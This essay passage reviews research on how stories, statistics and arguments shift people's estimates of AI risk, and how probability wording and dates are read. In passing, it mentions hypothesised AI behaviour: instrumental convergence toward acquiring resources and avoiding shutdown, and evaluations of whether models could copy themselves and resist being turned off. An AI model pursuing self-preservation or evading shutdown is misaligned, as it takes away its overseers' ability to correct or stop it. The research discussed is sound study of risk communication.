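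An average near zero can also hide conditions in which one kind of evidence is clearly more persuasive. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, examined 61 papers and concluded that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for example because a threat is severe, concerns health or affects them personally. They found that statistics are more persuasive when the threat is mild, is unrelated to health or affects other people. The severity of human extinction would therefore favor anecdotes about AI risk. But extinction isn't a health issue in the usual sense, and many people who hear about it don't picture it happening to them, both of which would favor statistics.

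Whether stories or statistics persuade better also depends on what one is trying to change. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014) reports that in health campaigns, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narratives raised both the sense of risk and the intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as whether the figures were local. Forecasters mainly want to change what people believe will happen, and statistics influenced beliefs more in the health studies. But statistics usually summarise counted cases, such as last year's deaths from a disease. Nobody has such counts for transformative AI, so a forecaster who replaces a story with an expert's estimate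 isn't using quite the same kind of evidence that did well in those studies.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that a story's main advantage may be that more people choose to watch it. Participants in several of their studies enjoyed the narrative version more than the factual one. But none of the head-to-head experiments let people choose whether to watch, so they didn't test this idea.

### The emails to state legislators

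Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories about AI attract the attention of busy American politicians. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the country. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random.

Some of the messages told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China, or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral, factual information with a fact sheet. The control messages described only the think tank and linked to its website. Each message also led with one of two frames, competition (the economic and geopolitical side of AI) or ethics (its social consequences). The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.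 Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Narratives raised engagement by 34 per cent over the control messages, and expert information by 28 per cent. The study's abstract gives these relative increases without base rates or confidence intervals. For illustration, suppose that 5 per cent of control offices engaged and that the three groups were equal in size, with about 2,430 offices each. Then 122 offices would have engaged in the control group, 156 with expert information and 163 with narratives, and about 93 per cent of the offices that received a narrative would not have engaged.

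In the same example, the two treatments differ by seven offices, which is too small a gap to rank them. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent margin of error on that gap is about 34 offices in either direction. If 20 per cent of control offices had engaged instead, the gap would be 29 offices and the margin about 60. Schiff and Schiff also do not rank the treatments in their actual data, and describe narratives as "just as effective" as expert information.

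That was still a surprise, because legislatures spend money on fellowships, task forces and technical staff on the assumption that complex subjects call for expertise. One might expect an office to open a fact sheet about AI and skip an anecdote. But part of both increases may be because a story or a fact sheet is more interesting to click on than an organisation's home page. The experiment compares useful content with an introduction to the sender, so it can't show how either kind of content would do against the rest of a legislator's inbox.

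The frame made no detectable difference in either party, and offices engaged as much with emails about ethics as with emails about competition. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff's 2022 dissertation, had found that American AI policy discussion gave a lot of attention to ethical questions but partly absorbed them into concerns about innovation and rivalry with other countries. Even so, legislators' offices in 2021 did not open only the emails about competition.

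Two other differences were larger than any the frame produced. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did legislatures in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in the first result, because the legislatures that most need outside information were the least likely to open it. The second result may make the study less applicable today, because the emails went out a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was new to most state politicians. If inexperience made offices more curious, the same emails might get a weaker response now.

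The experiment mainly measured attention, by recording whether someone in a legislator's office, perhaps an aide, clicked a link or joined a webinar. A legislator can open a story because she thinks it is nonsense. In an article about the study on a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff called narratives "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they hadn't asked anyone what they believed about AI before or after, and they didn't track votes.

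Research on other politicians shows that stories can get attention without gaining support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) studied how policy stories affect state legislators and reported that these stories can undermine support for early childcare policies. Stories also don't always get the most attention. Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg offered Danish politicians several kinds of information about public problems, including news stories. Poliscidata's *Why Politicians Click* reports that statistics and public opinion drew the most interest.

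### The As-If Machine

People who read a story about someone else may not see the problem as their own. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by having people write about themselves. Their topics were cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites, not AI risk, but the difficulty is similar because few people have lived through such events and most don't see how the events relate to them.

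A participant enters some facts about her life. The system uses them to generate likely consequences of the event, a plot, and the opening of a story in which the event has happened to her. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes, and whenever she pauses, the system offers a short continuation that she can accept or ignore. Participants accepted about 17 per cent of the suggestions, and accepting more made no difference to the results.

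In the science experiment, people wrote about having to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the satellite experiment, they wrote about a cyberattack that disrupted services such as card payments and navigation. Each experiment had two control groups. One read a story by experts on the same broad topic, which was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy in the science experiment and the everyday effects of a satellite attack in the other. The second control group used the same writing system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Afterwards everyone answered questions about how close the issue felt to their own lives and what the government should do. The table gives the advantage of writing about the risk, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

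| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against reading a story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) |
| Felt closeness, against writing about something else | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Policy attitudes, against reading a story | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Policy attitudes, against writing about something else | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

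The gains in closeness are large and almost the same for both topics. They are less surprising given that participants had just spent six minutes imagining how funding cuts might affect them personally, and one of the questions was whether they could clearly imagine this. The comparison with the expert-written stories is a stricter test, but it only compares two kinds of story, so it can't show how either would do against a fact sheet.

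The effects on policy attitudes were much less even. Writing about satellites changed people's views substantially, while writing about science funding changed them slightly or not at all. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had settled opinions on science funding. The news media had covered it about 30 times as much as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. In the science experiment, attitudes shifted among participants who said they knew little about the subject but barely moved among the rest. This explanation fits the evidence, but the satellite experiment also used different, more sensitive attitude questions, and the researchers acknowledge that other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

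Participants' comments suggest another limit. Some said the 14-month wait made the problem real for them, but others refused to believe it. One found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A concrete detail can make an event seem more likely, as the experiments on unpacking showed, but it also gives doubtful readers something specific to reject. Some participants got so involved in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about science funding as a public question, which is a drawback if the aim is to change a law. Participants gave all their answers right after writing, so the study doesn't show whether any of the effects lasted.

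Making a story personal doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 parents read either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from the future, signed by an invented stranger or by their own child. The letters did no better than the report at raising support for climate policies or donations to a reforestation charity, and letters from the reader's child did no better than letters from the stranger. This may be partly because reading a letter is less involving than writing a story. Another possible reason is that most adults made up their minds about climate change long ago, which makes it more like science funding than satellites.

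A good story about AI will therefore probably get some attention, though perhaps no more than a good fact sheet would, and make the risk feel closer to people who finish it. It is much less likely to change which policies they support. Its best chance of doing that is probably with readers who haven't yet formed a view, and state legislatures surely have fewer of those now than when Schiff and Schiff sent their emails.

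## How far arguments about AI risk change people's estimates

Plain arguments, like stories, seem to have the most effect on people who have not yet formed a view. The clearest evidence comes from a book talk where newcomers and self-described experts heard the same arguments.

### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they might be better able to interpret human goals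 than earlier kinds of AI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys taken before and after the event. In each survey, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that nobody does much to impede AI companies. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Counting each range as its midpoint, their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but that exaggerates the change because the median moves a whole range at a time. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and six moved down.

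The table groups people by how much they said they had heard or read about the subject before, leaving out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior exposure | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

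Kestin and Soares found no significant link between people's prior exposure to the subject and their estimates before the talk. Afterwards there was a link, and the people who had known least gave the highest estimates. Those who knew the subject well had presumably met the arguments already, so hearing them again shouldn't have changed their estimates. But if the arguments had moved them the first time, one would expect them to have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they didn't. Perhaps the effect of such arguments fades, or people later come across good replies. Or perhaps newcomers who choose to attend an evening talk with this title are unusually worried to begin with. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it ended when the event did.

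The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, half of them put the risk at about 50 per cent or higher, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

There was also no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. A split of 29 to six is too lopsided to be chance, but the argument isn't its only possible cause. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that everyone may die could feel awkward about giving a low number, even anonymously. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as some evidence that they had updated their beliefs. This is weak evidence, since a listener carried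 along by a good speaker would feel more confident too. Newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour on the subject.

### Short texts and the general public

Most people will never spend an hour on AI risk, so reading a single short text is closer to their ordinary exposure. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four polls that tested such texts on about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was, and gave the probability again. Ten of the texts argued that AI is dangerous. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

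In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. Reading an argument raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average. Estimates among the Harvard newcomers rose by 12 points, so being new to the subject can't be enough by itself to make people persuadable. The two groups differed in almost everything else, including how long they spent on the arguments and whether they had chosen to listen.

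An earlier, much smaller poll found the opposite. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate after reading an argument for AI risk, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, and only seven raised theirs. This was probably because AI Impacts had printed counterarguments underneath. When it removed them in later rounds, estimates went up overall. AI Impacts didn't assign the two versions at random, so this wasn't a proper experiment on counterarguments, but the reversal is large.

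Estimates rose at Harvard even though Kestin also raised counterarguments there. One difference is that Soares could answer him, whereas the poll's participants read the objections last, with no reply. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested printing a response after each counterargument, but said this might reverse the result again. If it did, these polls would mainly measure which side people had heard from most recently.

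How people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People using the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice when you don't remember the number, so some apparent persuasion or resistance is just imprecision. People using buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. AI Impacts suspects that buttons marked "under 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers feel more acceptable.

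The control text's results make it hard to rank the arguments. It came third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, as one would hope, but third from the top for being compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and cut his estimate from 26 per cent to zero. The order is also unreliable because only about 45 people read each text in the main poll. With that caveat, the texts that raised estimates most described familiar human processes getting out of control, while those about a new kind of agent raised them less.

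An appeal to expert opinion did worst, although advocates use it constantly. The reader who discussed counterarguments also suggested that this was because the text mentioned experts giving extinction a probability of, for example, 5 per cent. The average participant had started at 24 per cent, so a figure meant to alarm people may have reassured them.

AI Impacts calls its survey small and scrappy, and didn't check the analysis carefully. A larger and more conventional experiment also found little movement, although it was about jobs rather than extinction. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group was told this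 would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group got no date. Everyone then said when they expected automation to take their own and other people's jobs, how worried they were, and which government responses they supported.

Menon and Zhang tested whether people take a threat more seriously when it feels closer, and found little sign that they do. With the three dates combined, worry about unemployment rose modestly, but support for measures such as retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim that the disruption was two years away, but they didn't measure credibility. A significant result for one date but not the other two also doesn't show that the later date worked better, so it is safer to conclude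 that the date made little difference.

Some critics worry that arguments about AI risk are too persuasive and draw concern away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

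### AI experts and a five-minute reading

Someone who works on AI brings more knowledge to an argument, and more opinions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short text assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were:

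- a summary of the worry about AI's goals by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
- a warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies
- an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the control

After reading the texts, people were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to think that technical researchers should be concerned about them, but neither change was statistically significant. Readers liked Russell's text best, but an emotional scenario and a mainstream news article produced similar reactions. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews resist change.

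The experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The readings also took less than five minutes.

Field's evidence on what experts believe is more useful. Their answers fell into two clusters. In one, experts saw AI as a tool and expected future systems to have no goals of their own and people to always be able to turn them off. In the other, they saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The division between experts wasn't neat, though. Before the reading, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

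Experts who saw AI as a tool also knew less about AI safety research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. In the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

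Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which fits this explanation but accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. The correlation is just as consistent with the reverse explanation, since people who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to read about how. A better test would give sceptics far more than five minutes with the arguments, and two later-stage experiments by the Forecasting Research Institute come close to that.

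### Four months of debate

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity in four stages. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded participants for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

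Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI specialist put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For AI catastrophe, a broader category, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

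One participant, Peter McCluskey, thought the debate had been less thorough than it sounds. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, quotes him saying that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. He also thought that 59 questions were too many for participants to put enough effort into persuading each other on each one. McCluskey was one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, so he had some reason to think that better advocates would have persuaded more people. Still, the complaint was reasonable, and the organisers designed their next project partly to test it.

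### Twenty-two people look for a crux

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants, recommended for their ability to explain their views clearly, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, held one-to-one video calls with a member of the other group every two weeks, and had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts from organisations including DeepMind.

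The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics' median probability estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate explains little of even this slight convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, shortly after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited something like the evidence under discussion, a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose.

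The sceptics were hard to persuade, since the institute chose them because they had given AI extinction a probability below 1 per cent in the earlier tournament, where they had already been through four months of argument. Their failure to change their minds is therefore little evidence of how an undecided person would respond to 80 hours of the same process. But it makes it unlikely that the first tournament failed only because the sceptics hadn't had enough time.

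The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely they would then think an existential catastrophe was. The researchers used these estimates to work out what each person would think if the answer was no.

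The question that most reduced disagreement between sceptical and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. When the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant are ranked by how much of their disagreement the question would resolve, Blake and Yael are the median pair.

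| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability of catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Probability of catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than before. If they don't, the two will be closer, because Yael will worry less. To calculate the average gap, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts of a yes into one figure of 22.17 per cent, using the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the gaps by this figure gives

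0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, slightly less than the rounded numbers give. With either figure, the answer to one of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months is expected to narrow a gap of more than 20 points by about 1 point.

Even that point depends on whose forecast one uses. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because if she did, she ought to lower her estimate now. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using her 31.5 per cent chance of a yes, but falls to about 20.9 using Blake's 15 per cent. It narrows because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does. By this calculation, their disagreement about AI in 2100 depends very little on their disagreement about AI in 2030.

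The sceptics' expected movement was also bound to be small. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will raise it to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent. The median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 per cent if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. This tenfold increase would narrow the gap by less than one percentage point, and the median sceptic thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that evaluators would find those abilities.

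### Why the two sides stayed apart

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was much like the list the other side gave. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and sceptics knew that the concerned group saw no reliable way to give AI the right goals. Some people complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and someone can summarise an argument without fully appreciating why others find it convincing. But since both groups could state the opposing case after weeks of discussion, repeating it to them would probably achieve little.

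Strict definitions don't explain the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, which allows for billions of survivors, the medians were 1 per cent for the sceptics and 32 per cent for the concerned group.

Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. Both observations are reasonable, and neither group could refute the other's.

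Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much this matters. A person's odds after seeing some evidence should be

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1 per cent and a concerned person at 25 per cent agree that some new finding has a likelihood ratio of three. The concerned person's odds go from one in three to even, or 50 per cent. The sceptic's go from 1 in 999 to 3 in 999, or about 0.3 per cent. They interpreted the evidence identically, and the gap between them doubled. To bring the sceptic up to 25 per cent would take evidence with a ratio of 333, and an argument that people have been discussing for years is very unlikely to be that strong.

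A well-known theorem seems to rule out this kind of standoff. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with identical probabilities can't go on disagreeing once their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge between them. The forecasters could see each other's estimates and still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must fail for them. The most obvious possibility is that they started with different probabilities, but the theorem also assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and knows that the others are too, which is a demanding assumption for a group of 22 people.

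The two groups also had different standards of proof. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A sceptic called Gus objected to risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence". Some of Field's experts reacted similarly to their readings, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Someone with this standard would distrust another theoretical argument, even a good one.

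Both groups argued that an outcome requiring many steps is unlikely because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. Yael summarised their view as being that extinction looks "conjunctive", meaning that it needs many things to happen together, but wrote that in her own view non-extinction looks conjunctive. Eight weeks of discussion didn't settle which side was right.

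Some of the disagreement is about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. The two groups gave fairly similar probabilities to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including AI halving the population or causing very low well-being, with medians of 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. A sceptic who expects trouble in several centuries can therefore accept much of the concerned group's reasoning without raising their estimate of the risk by 2100.

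Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement in the tournament. They argue that it would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to confront them with the result. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

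The overestimate is good evidence that these participants misjudged how widely others shared their view. The pattern of extreme forecasts is weaker evidence. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far surpasses people should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century. Sceptics can also search for confirming evidence, for example by remembering every failed prediction of doom.

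Everyone who forecasts existential risk gets feedback on their accuracy slowly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned of this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament began, and added that there are few good short-term proxies. On the 38 short-range questions settled by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

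People's allegiances may also play a part. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would see such a change as a sign of important new information, but they can't rule out that participants would simply defer to their peers.

People with strong beliefs do change their minds about other subjects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which talking with an AI system substantially and durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The system used evidence tailored to each person's reasons for believing. But conspiracy theories are usually about past events, so there are facts to check. Scholars in adversarial collaborations can often run a study together, but even then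 they rarely agree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The sceptics and the concerned group could not directly test their forecasts for 2100. The closest they came was the question about METR. The sceptics said they would worry more if a particular demonstration took place, and the concerned group said they would worry less if it did not.

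## How probabilities, dates and charts are worded and read

The sceptics and the concerned participants knew each other's figures, but most people who hear about a forecast get a less precise version, such as a phrase like "a real possibility", a year in a headline or a line on a chart. Readers can draw very different conclusions from the same estimate depending on which of these they see, and the wording of a survey question can change the estimate itself.

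### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

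In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled that he then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the sentence, what they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The phrase had let them approve the same text while disagreeing about how likely the danger was. A precaution that costs half as much as the loss it would prevent is well worth buying if the probability of that loss is 80 per cent, but a waste of money if it is 20.

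Kent and a colleague drew up a scale to give such phrases fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, later adopted its own.

| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | IPCC phrase | IPCC range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
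| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |

Kent also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". He largely failed to persuade them. Some colleagues laughed at the scale, and others, whom he called the poets, thought it gave language a bogus precision. The poets also argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss the precise meaning however carefully the analyst chooses a word. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

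Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed how people in the intelligence world understood expressions of probability. It found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. Kesselman (2008) examined 58 years of American intelligence estimates and found that the wording never became consistent. The most common word was "will", which expresses a certainty that analysts almost never have.

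In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each phrase conveyed. Readers gave estimates closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, putting "very likely" well below 90 per cent and "very unlikely" well above 10. Access to the panel's scale, which gives a numerical range for each phrase, did little to correct this, but printing the range beside the phrase in the sentence brought estimates closer to the intended meaning. A later study in 24 countries gave similar results. Random error probably explains some of the bias, since a person who misjudges a phrase meaning 95 per cent has far more room to err downwards than upwards, but it can't explain why printing the numbers helped.

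Writers on transformative AI mostly express likelihood in phrases that aren't tied to numbers. When Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a reader could reasonably have taken that to mean 20 per cent or 80 per cent, as different members of Kent's board did with their own phrase.

### What numbers change

Intelligence officers have often resisted stating probabilities as numbers because they fear that "70 per cent" sounds more scientific than it is and will embolden a president. In 2017 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and the economist Richard Zeckhauser published experiments that tested this fear on national-security professionals. The participants considered hypothetical operations, with the relevant chances given in either words or numbers. Those who got numbers were less willing to support risky action and more inclined to gather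 further information first.

The same researchers found that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to judge probabilities themselves, especially participants whose judgments were poorest to begin with. Someone deciding about AI may therefore do better with "15 per cent" than with "unlikely", but a figure doesn't necessarily mean that the person offering it has thought harder than someone who offers an adjective. It is also unclear how using numbers would affect AI policy. In a proposed military strike, acting is clearly the risky option, but people disagree about whether building advanced AI or halting it is riskier.

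Forecasts about AI often come with both a probability and a story. Nathan Dieckmann, Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters studied this combination in 2009 by giving non-professionals forecasts of events such as terrorist attacks. When the forecast contained only a likelihood, participants used it regardless of their skill with numbers. When it also contained narrative evidence, the more numerate participants relied more on the stated likelihood and the less numerate relied more on the narrative. If this carries over to AI, two legislators who differ in numeracy could read the same scenario, labelled "10 per cent", and come away with quite different levels of alarm.

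The format of a probability question also affects the answers, particularly for very unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction. The median answer was several orders of magnitude lower when it asked for "one in" some number, and gave familiar rare events for comparison, than when it asked for a percentage. Many people who answer "1 per cent" seem to mean only that the chance is small.

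An exact figure can also be reported as the probability of the wrong event. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked the experts something different, which was to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. Suppose every member of a 100-person panel is certain that 23 of them will pick the rapid scenario and 50 will pick a slower one. Their average answer is 23 per cent, yet none of them sees any chance that the rapid scenario will be picked most often. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to match the question it had asked.

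### The most likely year, the median and the condition

Dates cause similar trouble, because a forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many years. The table shows an invented forecast for the arrival of AGI.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7% | 7% |
| 2028 | 14% | 21% |
| 2029 | 11% | 32% |
| 2030 | 8% | 40% |
| 2031 | 6% | 46% |
| 2032 | 5% | 51% |
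| 2033–2040 | 20% | 71% |
| 2041–2060 | 12% | 83% |
| After 2060 | 7% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year in which the running total of probability passes 50 per cent, here 2032. They differ because the distribution is skewed, with a short run of early years and a long tail of late ones. The forecast has no average date because it gives some probability to the event never happening.

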